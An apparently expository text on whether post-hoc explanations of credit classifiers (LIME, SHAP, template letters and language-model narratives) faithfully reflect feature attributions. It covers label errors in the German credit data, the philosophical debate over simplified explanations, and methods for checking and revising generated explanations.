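| Assets | none known | −0.164 | important |
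| Savings account | less than 100 | −0.152 | important |
| Housing | free | +0.089 | minor |
| Duration (months) | 24 | −0.077 | minor |
| Credit history | delayed payments | +0.061 | minor |
| Other credit | none | +0.040 | minor |
| Credit value | 4870 | −0.034 | minor |
| Purpose | car (new) | +0.008 | minor |

The text begins with the decision to refuse credit. It then gives the total influence of the features as "81.0% to refuse credit, versus 19.0% to give credit". The current account comes next, with the comment that "this produced 40% of the whole decision". The other eight features follow without individual numbers.

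The text is faithful if it agrees with the attributions on sign, order and value. All nine signs are right. The order is slightly off because the text groups the minor features by direction, which puts housing after duration and credit value even though both have smaller weights. One value has also changed, from "none known" to "none", so an applicant whose assets the bank never asked about would read that she has none.

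### Where the percentages come from

The absolute values of the nine weights add up to 1.033. The five negative weights make up 81.0% of that total (0.836), and the four positive ones 19.0%. The current account's weight, 0.409, is 39.6% of the total, or "40% of the whole decision".

These percentages are shares of the surrogate's weights. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's probability of refusing, though a reader could easily mistake 81.0% for it. Nor does the 40% measure how much the current account contributed to the real decision, which the neural network made and nobody divided into shares.

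The percentages also leave out the size of the effects. A weight of −0.409 means that the surrogate's probability of credit is 41 percentage points lower than it would be with a different kind of account. This figure is close to the stated 40% only because the weights happen to add up to roughly 1. If every weight were ten times smaller, the account would make a difference of only four percentage points, but the text would be the same.

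### Delayed payments that counted in the applicant's favour

According to the text, the applicant's delayed payments counted slightly towards giving credit. The most likely explanation is that the label is wrong, but a reader might conclude that paying late helps or that the bank's computer is broken.

The labels follow the documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), where the applicant's code for credit history means "delay in paying off in the past". A year after Forrest and colleagues published their paper, the repository warned of "severe errors in the coding information" and provided a corrected version in *South German Credit* (2019). According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the codes for foreign workers were also reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German.

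The applicant is the fifth record in Hugging Face's *german credit from r*, a copy of the data with the old labels; all nine values match. mlr-org's *Encoding and Scaling* (2025) shows the same record with the corrected codes, and *German Credit Series* (Binder, Pfisterer and Lang, 2020) lists what those codes mean.

| Feature | In the text | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Current account | in debit | no current account |
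| Assets | none | real estate |
| Savings account | less than 100 | unknown, or no savings account |
| Housing | free | own |
| Credit history | delayed payment | existing credits paid back on time so far |
| Purpose | car (new) | other |

So the applicant had paid on time, which unsurprisingly counted in favour of credit. The main reason in the text is also wrong, because the applicant had no current account, rather than one in debit. Even the credit value of 4870 isn't the real amount, because somebody transformed the amounts with an unknown formula before releasing the data.

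Mislabeling a code doesn't change the weights, because the name doesn't affect how the classifier responds to the code. The weights could match the classifier perfectly, and the text could match the weights, and the applicant would still receive a letter full of false statements about herself. Comparing the text with LIME's table would not reveal the errors, because the table has the same wrong labels, but the applicant would probably notice them at once.

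### What the text leaves out

The text doesn't include the surrogate's **intercept**, the number to which the surrogate adds the weights. The nine weights add up to −0.639, so the surrogate's probability of credit is the intercept minus 0.639. Forrest and colleagues report neither the intercept nor the classifier's own probability. Here are three possibilities, assuming that the bank gives credit at a probability of 0.5 or more:

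| Intercept | Surrogate's probability of credit | With a different kind of current account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

(An intercept above 1 is possible because a linear surrogate isn't limited to valid probabilities.) All three applicants would get the same text, though the first was far from getting credit and the third only just missed it. The percentages make this worse, because someone who subtracts the account's 40% from the 81% is left with 41% for refusal against 19% for credit. They will conclude that a different account wouldn't have helped, when in the second and third rows it would have been enough.

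The text also omits the quality of the fit and the variation between runs, so a reader will naturally assume that it describes the classifier itself and that the bank would get the same explanation if it ran the method again. Forrest and colleagues report no R² and show the weights from a single run. The weights for assets and savings differ by only 0.012, so a second run might swap their order, and the weight of +0.008 for the purpose of the loan might well change sign. Their table prints weights to as many as 19 decimal places, which suggests more precision than a single run can support.

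The sentences also omit what each weight is measured against, which by default is a mixture of all the other categories. In the corrected data, 726 of the 1,000 applicants had a current account. Of these, 394 had a balance of at least 200 marks or a year of salary payments, 63 had a smaller balance and 269 were overdrawn. The applicant's −0.409 is therefore relative to a group in which more than half had the best kind of account.

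Someone who opens an account because of the letter won't start in that position. Binder and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to most of the same data. Compared with having no account, being overdrawn lowers the log-odds of default (a scale for probabilities) by 0.46 in their model, having a small balance by 0.88, and having the best kind of account by 1.76. The average reduction for the mixture is 1.20. Their classifier is not the neural network, but it shows how much can depend on which alternative the applicant has in mind.

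The choice of comparison can also change which features seem important. In an example from SelfExplainML's software guide, *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, the hour of the day, 11 am, contributes heavily to a prediction. When the software compares the case with the average instead, the contribution becomes negligible because 11 am is close to the average hour. The surrogate is the same in both versions, and the difference moves into the intercept.

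The same thing would happen to the refused applicant. If we compare them with the average applicant, each weight shrinks by the share of people who have the same value. For savings, that share is 60%, so the weight falls from −0.152 to −0.060. Only 11% share the applicant's housing category, so that weight falls only from +0.089 to +0.079. Savings would then have a smaller weight than housing, even though savings is described as important in the text and housing as minor.

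The reader also doesn't learn which bin a number fell into. If Forrest and colleagues used LIME's default bins, the applicant's 24 months fell into the bin for loans of more than 18 and up to 24 months. The surrogate treats all durations outside that bin alike, so it predicts that a 30-month loan would improve the applicant's chances as much as a 12-month loan. Few people who read that a duration of 24 months counted against them would ask for a longer loan. They would probably be right, since each extra month increases the risk in Binder and colleagues' model, but they would be relying on common sense, because the weight doesn't show whether a shorter or longer loan is better.

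A list of separate features suggests that each one acts alone, so it hides any interactions between them. For instance, the neural network may have treated a missing current account differently for large and small loans, and neither the surrogate nor the text could show this.

Features that usually occur together cause a similar problem. In the text with corrected labels, the applicant's own home counts in favour of credit (+0.089) and the applicant's real estate counts against it (−0.164), but these are probably the same house. Of the fifty applicants whom Forrest and colleagues set aside, six were in this housing category, and five of those six were also in this property category. In Binder and colleagues' model, the two effects are almost equal and opposite, at −0.69 and +0.68. An applicant who reads only that her assets counted against her does not learn that another effect may cancel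 this one out.

Finally, a weight is not a causal effect or a piece of advice, although the word "produced" sounds causal. As earlier examples showed, the classifier may not respond to a change in the input as the surrogate predicts. Even if it did, an applicant who opened an account just to change the entry would be no better able to repay the loan.

### Shorter lists and vague words

Forrest and colleagues thought nine features were too many for readers and recommended mentioning only the important ones. Leaving out the others would change the percentages if the template still calculated them from the features shown.

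| Features shown | Share for refusal | Current account's share |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 81% | 40% |
| Top five | 90% | 46% |
| Top three | 100% | 56% |

If the text listed only three features, it would contain nothing in the applicant's favour, and the reader might conclude that the classifier found nothing favourable. But the four positive weights add up to 0.197, more than the weight for assets. A short list could include at least the strongest feature on each side, or give the total weight of the omitted features.

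Replacing numbers with words causes other problems. The text uses "minor" for weights from 0.008 to 0.089, so the largest is more than ten times the smallest. Together, the six minor features make up 30% of the total weight. "Minor" also wrongly suggests that a feature couldn't have changed the outcome. In the third row of the intercept table, where the surrogate's probability was 0.46, removing the effect of the loan's duration would raise it to 0.54 and get the applicant the loan.

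### What readers understood

Forrest and colleagues recruited 39 people through social media. A software error split them unevenly, so 16 saw the table and 23 saw the text. Both groups answered the same seven questions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the format had no effect.

| Question | Table | Text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.96 | 0.399 |
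| Most influential feature (share correct) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.622 |
| Features that favoured credit (share correct) | 0.90 | 0.64 | below 0.0001 |
| Features that favoured refusal (share correct) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.113 |
| "The decision was close" (1 to 5, 1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.037 |
| Own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | 0.043 |
| Trust in a decision explained this way (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.35 | 0.471 |

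People who read the text thought they understood the decision better, but they were worse at identifying what had counted in the applicant's favour. Every row of the table has a plus or minus sign, while in the text the positive features appear only in the last sentence, which begins almost exactly like the one before it. Some readers may also have refused to believe that delayed payments helped.

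The text group scored higher on the question of whether the decision was close. Forrest and colleagues counted "disagree strongly" as correct, but as the three intercepts show, neither the table nor the text gives enough information to tell. The text group probably relied on the 81% and 19%, which look like a wide margin. If so, this result measures how persuasive the percentages were, and the table group's more cautious answers were more reasonable.

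The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. With seven independent questions and no real differences, there would be a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, so 0.037 and 0.043 are not strong evidence. The p-value below 0.0001 seems to come from counting every feature that a participant ticked or left blank as a separate answer. If each of the 39 participants had given a single right or wrong answer, scores of 0.90 and 0.64 would give a p-value of about 0.07.

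The participants were also unusual, in that 31 of the 39 were men and all but four had at least a bachelor's degree. They read about only one application, and it was a stranger's. Forrest and colleagues write that they chose someone recorded in the data as a good risk, to imitate an applicant with a reason to complain, but both public copies of the data list this borrower as a bad risk.

Forrest and colleagues concluded that their questions needed improvement because most tested whether people could find facts in the explanation, not whether they could reason with it. They suggested asking whether the applicant should challenge the decision. That would be a much better test, although these materials might not contain enough information for anyone to answer it.

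### One sentence rewritten

The sentence about the current account has 32 words. It calls the account the greatest contribution to the decision, gives its value as "in debit" and credits it with 40% of the whole decision. A version that claims only what the weight supports might read:

> We ran LIME once to build a simple model of the classifier around this application. In that model, if nothing else in the application changes, the probability of credit is 41 percentage points lower with a current account recorded as "in debit" than the average for the other kinds of account. We did not measure how closely the simple model matches the classifier, and you can't use the figure to predict what would happen if you changed your account.

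This has 78 words, and it still assumes that the label is right and that LIME ran with its default settings. The first and last sentences could cover the whole letter, with a small change to the ending, but the middle one would have to appear nine times. That would make the letter tedious and about 370 words long, compared with about 175 for the original text.

If a bank measured the fit and queried the classifier about a few specific accounts beforehand, it could replace most of these caveats with a result, such as "With an account holding 200 marks, you would still have been refused."

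### Other template systems

*Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, by Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, describes ExpliClas, an earlier rule-based system that produces charts and text for classifiers built with the WEKA software. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) applies templates to saliency maps, which show how much each word of a text contributed to a prediction.

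To train a language model to describe charts of attributions, Burton and colleagues asked eight computer scientists to write 700 descriptions of charts from LIME, SHAP and two other methods. They checked the descriptions by hand and accepted only 469. Even people who know the field, with the chart in front of them, failed to describe it correctly and completely about a third of the time.

Burton and colleagues print an example description for a wine that a classifier rated as high quality with a probability of 94.37%. The description presents this as the likelihood that the classifier is correct, which holds only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 94% of the time when it gives a probability of 94%. The description then attributes the other 5.63% to four features with negative weights. Those weights add up to 8.4 percentage points, so without them the surrogate's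 probability would be above 100%.

*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent template. It uses SHAP values to separate the features that support the prediction from those that count against it, and describes each numerical feature as above or below average. The prediction comes first, followed by "because" and the supporting features in order of importance. A final sentence covers anything that "detracted from this prediction". In the paper's example, a customer will probably leave a phone company because of a monthly contract, a fibre-optic connection, no technical support and above-average monthly charges.

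Comparing numbers with the average suits SHAP, which starts from the average prediction. But the sentence omits the weights, so readers can't tell whether the contract accounts for nearly all of the prediction or only slightly more than the monthly charges do.

Rossberg and colleagues also shortened the list differently. They trained the classifier on only five features, so the explanation could mention all of them, instead of hiding all but the top ones. One version used the five most informative features, and the other used features that people had also rated as easy to understand. When 60 people compared explanations from the two versions, they chose the easier features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone company and 200 of 300 for medical data. Separate ratings by 59 other people showed no significant difference. Both tests measured how well people thought they understood, as the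 self-ratings in Forrest and colleagues' test did.

Accuracy was almost the same in the two versions, but the comparison with a classifier that uses every feature is more important. For the phone company, five features were enough. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was about 75%, compared with 73% for a less carefully tuned model that used all 19. On the medical data, balanced accuracy was about 75% with five features and 83% with all 24.

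## When a simplified explanation is acceptable and when it misleads

Any explanation short enough for a letter leaves something out. Rudin thinks this is a reason to stop using post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions, such as who gets parole, and to use models that people can read instead. Several philosophers reply that scientists simplify all the time, and that a simplified account can help people understand something better than an exact one would.

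### Rudin's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched the classifier everywhere would be the classifier, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that doesn't match it everywhere is wrong somewhere.
3. The reader can't tell where.
4. High-stakes decisions therefore shouldn't rest on it.

An explanation can also match the outputs while naming the wrong features, as in the late-fee example. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that somebody will be arrested "because they are black". Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of a similar mistake. It fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded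 that COMPAS itself depended on race. Comparing outputs won't reveal errors of this kind, so the problem is worse than the four steps suggest.

A partial explanation, on the other hand, can be entirely true. If the bank tells the refused applicant that she would have scored 26 with debts of £10,000 and no missed payment, that is exactly true, though it leaves out almost everything about the classifier. Defenders of LIME can similarly reply that a local explanation is meant to be accurate only near one case.

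How good this reply is depends on what "near" means. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe a local explanation as a region around the case plus a simple rule for that region. If the region contains only the case itself, the rule can be perfectly accurate, but it just repeats the prediction. If the region covers everybody, the rule has to replace the classifier. A useful explanation lies in between, and the reader needs to know how far it extends, which LIME's list of weights doesn't show. By default, LIME doesn't concentrate on small changes either, as the weight of −16 for the applicant on £72,100 showed.

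Günther and colleagues suspect that better methods won't solve this. They conjecture that only simple classifiers allow useful local explanations of every case, and they prove one version of that claim.

Rudin's claim that one can't trust any explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect is too strict as a general rule. A doctor can sensibly use a test that is right 90% of the time, because the doctor knows the error rate and can order a second test. But an applicant who receives a single letter can't tell where its explanation is wrong, doesn't know the error rate, and can't get a second explanation to compare.

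An applicant might join forces with other applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor who collects a random sample of people, along with each person's decision and explanation, but has no other access to the classifier. To estimate what share of explanations have an error rate above some limit, the auditor applies each explanation's rule to the other people in its region and counts how often the result doesn't match the decision they received. If the regions are small, hardly anybody in the sample falls into anybody else's region, so the auditor has little to check. Regions also shrink quickly as the number of features grows. A region that includes half of all applicants on each of 30 independent features covers about one applicant in a billion.

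Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations of typical modern classifiers, and that an auditor would need more access to the model, of the kind the bank already has.

The last step of Rudin's argument depends on what people use the explanation for. At the invented bank, the refusal rests on the score, and the explanation affects what the applicant does next. In a hospital, a doctor may use the explanation to decide whether to follow the classifier. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that inexact explanations can still help with that decision. It cites a 2024 study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the output. But it also cites studies in which explanations made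 people defer more to the AI, or worsened the combined performance of people and AI. The radiologists could look at the highlighted part of the X-ray and judge for themselves, but a loan applicant has nothing comparable to look at.

### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that LIME's surrogate computes something different from the classifier and sometimes gives different outputs, but argues that it can still give people a significant degree of understanding. Scientists' models often contain deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, and people learn from them anyway.

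The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It ignores interactions between molecules, which make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. A more extreme example is a model of why vampire bats share food with bats that failed to find any, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are plainly false, but they remove the effects of chance, making it easier to see how returning favours pays off in the long run.

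Fleisher argues that LIME has the same three benefits. Its weighted sum is simple enough to follow. Leaving a feature out signals that it makes no important difference. And by focusing on cases like the applicant's, LIME picks out the patterns she cares about from the huge number in the classifier.

The comparison with the gas law is weakest for the features LIME leaves out. A physicist sets molecular interactions to zero because they hardly matter. LIME may leave a feature off its list because it has no effect, because the list was too short, or because it matters only further from the case being explained. The refused applicant's income had a weight of zero in the exact surrogate, though an income of £80,000 would have got her the loan. Fleisher also argues that LIME's focus on small changes suits applicants, who are more likely to make small changes than large ones. This is a good argument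 for methods that examine small changes, but default LIME isn't one of them.

Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may currently be rare, because the methods give conflicting explanations and people can fool them. Fleisher is defending the methods against the claim that post-hoc explanations can't work even in principle, and that defence succeeds.

Even a successful idealisation of a classifier describes only the classifier. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough to show how the world works. A model can predict outcomes correctly through a process unlike the one that produces them. If the bank learns that its classifier favours people with eight years in one job, it has a hypothesis about why people repay loans, which it would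 have to test in some other way.

### Telling an idealisation from a deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood by itself isn't the problem, but thinks defenders of LIME still have to show that its falsehoods are harmless. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. Like the gas law, the model contained a deliberate falsehood, but this one mattered because it put too much of the blame on farms. The simplification was later dropped.

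Sullivan proposes four checks:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for, and is that the right aim here? |
| Practice | What kind of simplification is it, and what justifies it? |
| Ideals and rules | Does it pass a test showing that it distorts only what makes no difference? |
| Presentation | Do readers understand its purpose and its limits? |

For the test in the third row, Sullivan considers two main rules. One requires the explanation model to give the same output as the classifier for every input. LIME and SHAP fail this, and it wouldn't show that they had named the right features anyway. The other, called elimination, looks at the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant:

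b(X − Y) = b(X)

Here b is the classifier's decision, X is the full set of features, and Y is any subset of the supposedly irrelevant ones. Removing Y should leave the decision unchanged. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested this. But researchers have designed classifiers so that both LIME and SHAP miss their most important feature, which suggests that neither method passes this test reliably.

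The rule also needs a definition of "removing". Suppose the refused applicant's explanation names only her debts and her missed payment. Replacing the effects of her income and her time in the job with their averages gives a score of 50, so the bank still refuses her and the explanation passes. Replacing her income with £80,000 gives a score of 32, and the explanation fails.

A simplified explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know its limits. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare local approximations with Newtonian physics, which works well for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know these limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that anyone who receives an approximation likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it fails, and where nobody has checked.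 They consider approximations useful to experts who know this, but doubt that they are much use to people affected by a decision.

Fleisher thinks they underestimate how much understanding scientific models provide. But Sullivan points out that the gas law's usual readers know some physics, so the example is weak evidence of what an applicant would learn from a letter.

### Three simplifications

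Suppose the bank's letter leaves out time in the job, the feature with the smallest effect. The bank would have refused the original applicant with or without her eight years in the job, so the letter still explains the refusal almost as well. Fleisher defends this sort of omission, though Mittelstadt and colleagues would want the bank to mention in the letter that the list is incomplete.

Another applicant has the same debts and missed payment, an income of £80,000 and three years in her job. She scores 30 + 14 + 12 − 20 = 36, which is just enough for a refusal. In two years she will score 32 and can have the loan. Time in the job still has the smallest effect, but if the letter leaves it out, she won't learn that she only needs to wait. Before omitting a feature, a bank therefore has to check whether it could have changed the decision, rather than go by the size of its weight alone.

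Describing an interaction, such as the one between "free" and "prize" in the spam filter, as two separate effects is more dangerous. Suppose a second bank starts every applicant at 26 points, adds 14 for large debts, a missed payment or both, and refuses anyone who scores 36 or more. An applicant with both problems scores 40. SHAP, with an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, gives each problem 7 points. These numbers add up correctly, but if the letter reports them, she will expect paying off her debts to lower her score to 33 and get her accepted, when she would still score 40 and be refused.

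Elimination doesn't catch this mistake, because it tests only the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings wouldn't change their mind, since it may have lost one. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A sentence can express this condition, but fixed weights for legs and wings can't. The second bank could write, "Either your debts or your missed payment would have been enough for a refusal." This is no harder to read than the misleading version, so the need for a short letter doesn't justify misleading the applicant.

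Reversing the sign of a feature's influence to fit common sense is the clearest case of a misleading simplification. In the text that Forrest and colleagues tested, delayed payments counted slightly towards giving credit. A writer who found this absurd could move them to the reasons for refusal. The text would sound more sensible, but the reported share of influence towards refusal would rise from 81% to 87%.

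Fleisher's defence doesn't cover this. An idealisation distorts some things to make a pattern clearer, but here the distortion is in the pattern itself. It would also have hidden the odd sign, which pointed to the wrong label in the data. If such a weight is too small to matter, the bank can leave it out. Otherwise it should check the label and the classifier before it sends anything.

### An experiment on truth and completeness

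In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied two qualities of an explanation: completeness (how much of the system it describes) and soundness (how truthful each part is). Omitting a feature makes an explanation less complete, while splitting an interaction or reversing a sign makes it less sound.

Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a program chose for them. The program searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for 15 with similar tastes and used their listening to pick artists. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Participants received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it.

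To make an explanation less sound, the researchers trained a simpler tree to imitate the 100 real ones and explained the simpler tree instead. That tree is a surrogate, like LIME's, but not a local one. To make an explanation less complete, they showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out other information, such as an overview of the whole process.

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Main results |
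|---|---|---|---|
| High (a sample of the real trees) | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Medium (one imitation tree) | Medium | 5 | Most scores near the bottom |
| High (a sample of the real trees) | Low | 4 | Scores among the worst |
| Low (an imitation tree with one feature) | High | 4 | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, and that truthful but incomplete explanations left people confused. They had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Some people who saw the one-feature tree noticed something was wrong, and one couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness but never energy.

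With four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive. The scoring also favoured the more complete explanations, because it covered how the whole program worked and only the two high-completeness groups received the overview. The researchers marked it as an error if somebody thought that a single decision tree had chosen the song, which is what the medium version showed. That is hard on the participants, but it illustrates how somebody who reads an unsound explanation correctly ends up with a false belief.

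Even a complete explanation didn't prevent false assumptions. All participants had a full list of the features the program used, yet every one at some point thought it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice.

How an explanation presents its details may matter as much as how many it includes. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports a test of explanations that trace an output to training data. People preferred summaries because they found them comfortable. Those who could reveal more detail step by step took in much more, with about the same mental effort. Showing all the detail at once didn't reliably help people criticise the output.

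### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanations disagree partly about facts. Rudin maintains that for tables with meaningful features, readable models usually predict about as well as black boxes. Fleisher agrees for many uses but notes that many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Experiments can settle this for any particular task, as well as whether doctors make better decisions with explanations and whether the features missing from a LIME list make no difference.

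Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a split between factivists, who think genuine understanding requires completely true explanations, and non-factivists, who think approximations can provide it. *SIDEs* gives a more practical example, in which an applicant's gender was the biggest influence on a bank's refusal, but paying off her debts would also have reversed it. Sullivan considers it legitimate for the bank to tell her about the debts as advice, but giving them as the explanation for the refusal would hide the discrimination.

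Rudin suggests calling the results of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Under those names, the results would be just as useful to a developer looking for patterns in a classifier. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants more than a trend. In her case Fleisher is almost as strict as Rudin, requiring that if the bank tells her that her income was too low, her income must really have driven the decision.

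## Language models that write the explanation

Because a language model can write anything, its explanations read more naturally than a template's, but they can also contradict the attributions in its prompt. Researchers have therefore had to develop ways of checking the explanations.

### From attributions to prose

One early system was Explingo, which MIT researchers presented in 2024. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes its two parts, both of which use a language model. The narrator turns a SHAP explanation into a paragraph in the style of three to five human-written examples. The grader then scores the paragraph for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The researchers hoped to limit mistakes by leaving only the wording to the language model. But the more style rules they added, the more errors appeared, and they had to find and fix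 these one at a time.

In 2025, Martens and colleagues published SHAPstories, which asks a language model for a connected story about the prediction instead of a list of features. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a longer prompt of the same kind. It contains:

1. a description of the data and of what the classifier predicts
2. an explanation of what SHAP values mean
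3. the person's details, next to averages for people who were accepted, with the predicted probability and the threshold
4. the three features with the largest SHAP values, in order
5. the task, which is to explain the decision and what to do next in at most 250 words, without printing any SHAP values.

One of their cases comes from the German credit data. The classifier gave the applicant a 70% probability of being a bad risk, above the 25% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the main reason for the refusal was the length of the loan, 48 months compared with about 18 for approved applicants. It listed the low current account balance second and said the applicant's credit history counted slightly in favour. All of this matches the SHAP values.

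The letter also contains claims that no SHAP value supports. It explains that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and advises the applicant to ask for a loan of closer to 18 months. The prompt asked for a reason and advice, which the attributions don't contain, so the language model had to supply them.

### Checking rank, sign and value

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (March 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, and an ordinary program compares them with the SHAP table.

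Suppose a language model wrote this to the refused applicant at the invented bank: "The main reason was your £12,000 of existing debts, followed by the missed payment on your record. Your income of £30,000 and your eight years in the same job also counted against you." The table compares this text with her SHAP values.

| Feature | Rank in the text | Rank by SHAP | Direction in the text | Direction by SHAP | Value correct? |
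|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 1 | 2 | against her | against her | yes |
| Missed payment | 2 | 1 | against her | against her | yes |
| Income | 3 | 3 | against her | against her | yes |
| Time in job | 4 | 4 | against her | for her | yes |

Rank accuracy is 50%, sign accuracy 75% and value accuracy 100%. Swapping two features makes both their ranks wrong, so rank accuracy tends to look worse than the other two.

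Studies use different rules for values that a text leaves out. *An Agentic Approach* counts a missing value as correct, and Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude it from the calculation. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave a score of zero to texts that deliberately contained no values. A text with no values could therefore score 100%, receive no score or score 0%, so we can't compare value accuracy across these studies.

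The reading step matters even more than the scoring rule. Musicco and colleagues checked the same texts with a program that searches for set phrases such as "raises" and "lowers", and again with a language model. For texts from their own version of Explingo, agreement on signs was 0.075 with the program and 0.999 with the language model. The directions were probably almost all correct, but Explingo's short sentences rarely expressed them in the program's set phrases.

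### What revision gains

*An Agentic Approach* also sends the errors back to the language model that wrote the text. If the program finds the wrong value for savings, it reports a value error in "savings" to the model, which then rewrites the text.

The researchers tested this on 100 cases from five datasets, with four features in each explanation. An older DeepSeek model wrote four sets of first drafts, and the researchers started from the worst set to leave more room for improvement. Thirty of the 100 drafts in that set contained at least one error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number with errors fell to six after one revision and three after two. Average sign accuracy rose from 0.958 to 1, and average rank accuracy from 0.905 to 0.990.

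Claude needed feedback only on which feature was wrong and how, because it could find the right answer in the prompt. Other models also needed the feedback to explain what to change. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 texts unfaithful without that explanation and five with it.

In another version of the system, an extra language model suggested ways to make the text flow better. With Claude, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 to 20, then rose to 28, and average rank accuracy fell to 0.860, below its starting point. The suggestions included grouping similar features, which changes their order, and reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. Explingo's researchers had found the same conflict between style and faithfulness when they added style rules.

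The fall from 30 errors to three depends on the checker, which sometimes misreads a text. When a text said that one feature "slightly" improved the odds and the next gave them a "minor" boost, it was hard to tell which feature mattered more. The same 100 drafts had a rank accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on which language model read them. A majority vote among five models usually helped, but with Claude as the writer, 18 misreadings remained, and in four of those all five models were wrong.

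The researchers reviewed the texts that the checker still rejected and found that some were arguably fine, so the true number of errors may be lower than three. But they didn't review the texts it accepted, relying instead on an earlier study in which a similar checker had let no errors through.

### One audited refusal

In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng audited a text from their own credit system. It concerned a 34-year-old applicant who earned $92,000, rented a home and had no earlier default on file. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the classifier estimated the probability of default at 94%.

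The obvious explanation is that the loan was as large as a year's income. The loan amount had an attribution of +0.33, about three times that of the next feature, which fits this explanation. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft released in 2023, wrote the text. Its prompt gave the direction of each of the four highest-ranked features both in words and as a signed number.

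| Feature | Attribution | Text by phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | raises risk (+0.33) | not mentioned |
| Renting | raises risk | raises risk |
| Venture purpose | lowers risk (−0.072) | raises risk |
| Income | lowers risk (−0.057) | raises risk |
| Age | lowers risk (−0.009) | raises risk |

Phi-2 gave the wrong direction for three of the four factors it named and omitted the most important one. Age was in the applicant's profile but not among the four features listed in the prompt. The text described the venture as "a unique factor that sets this case apart". It was also five sentences long, although the prompt specified two or three. A loan officer who relied on it would tell the applicant that their income had counted against them, and wouldn't mention that they had asked for too much money.

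Pratama and Tseng suggest that what phi-2 had learned about credit in general overrode the attributions. That may explain the error about the business venture, which many people would expect to be risky. It can't explain the error about income, because a high income normally suggests a safe borrower, and the attributions also showed it lowering the risk. A simpler explanation is that phi-2 had to account for a high risk and presented whatever stood out in the profile as a reason for it.

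Pratama and Tseng also connect the failure to problems in the attributions. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the test cases, but their rankings of those eight had a correlation of only 0.43, which could easily be chance. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. The top four features by SHAP carried 72.3% of the total attribution in an average case, so the list in the prompt left out more than a quarter of it. The direction of some features also varied between applicants. Income, for example, had its more common sign in only 53% of cases.

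These problems limit how good any explanation from this system could be, but they don't explain why phi-2 reversed directions that were in its prompt. It is also unclear how the system determined those directions, because Pratama and Tseng write that averaging SHAP and LIME discards the signs.

They propose three checks for every text:

- **Membership:** every feature in the text was in the list of drivers.
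- **Direction:** every feature in the text has the same direction as in the attributions.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the feature with the largest attribution.

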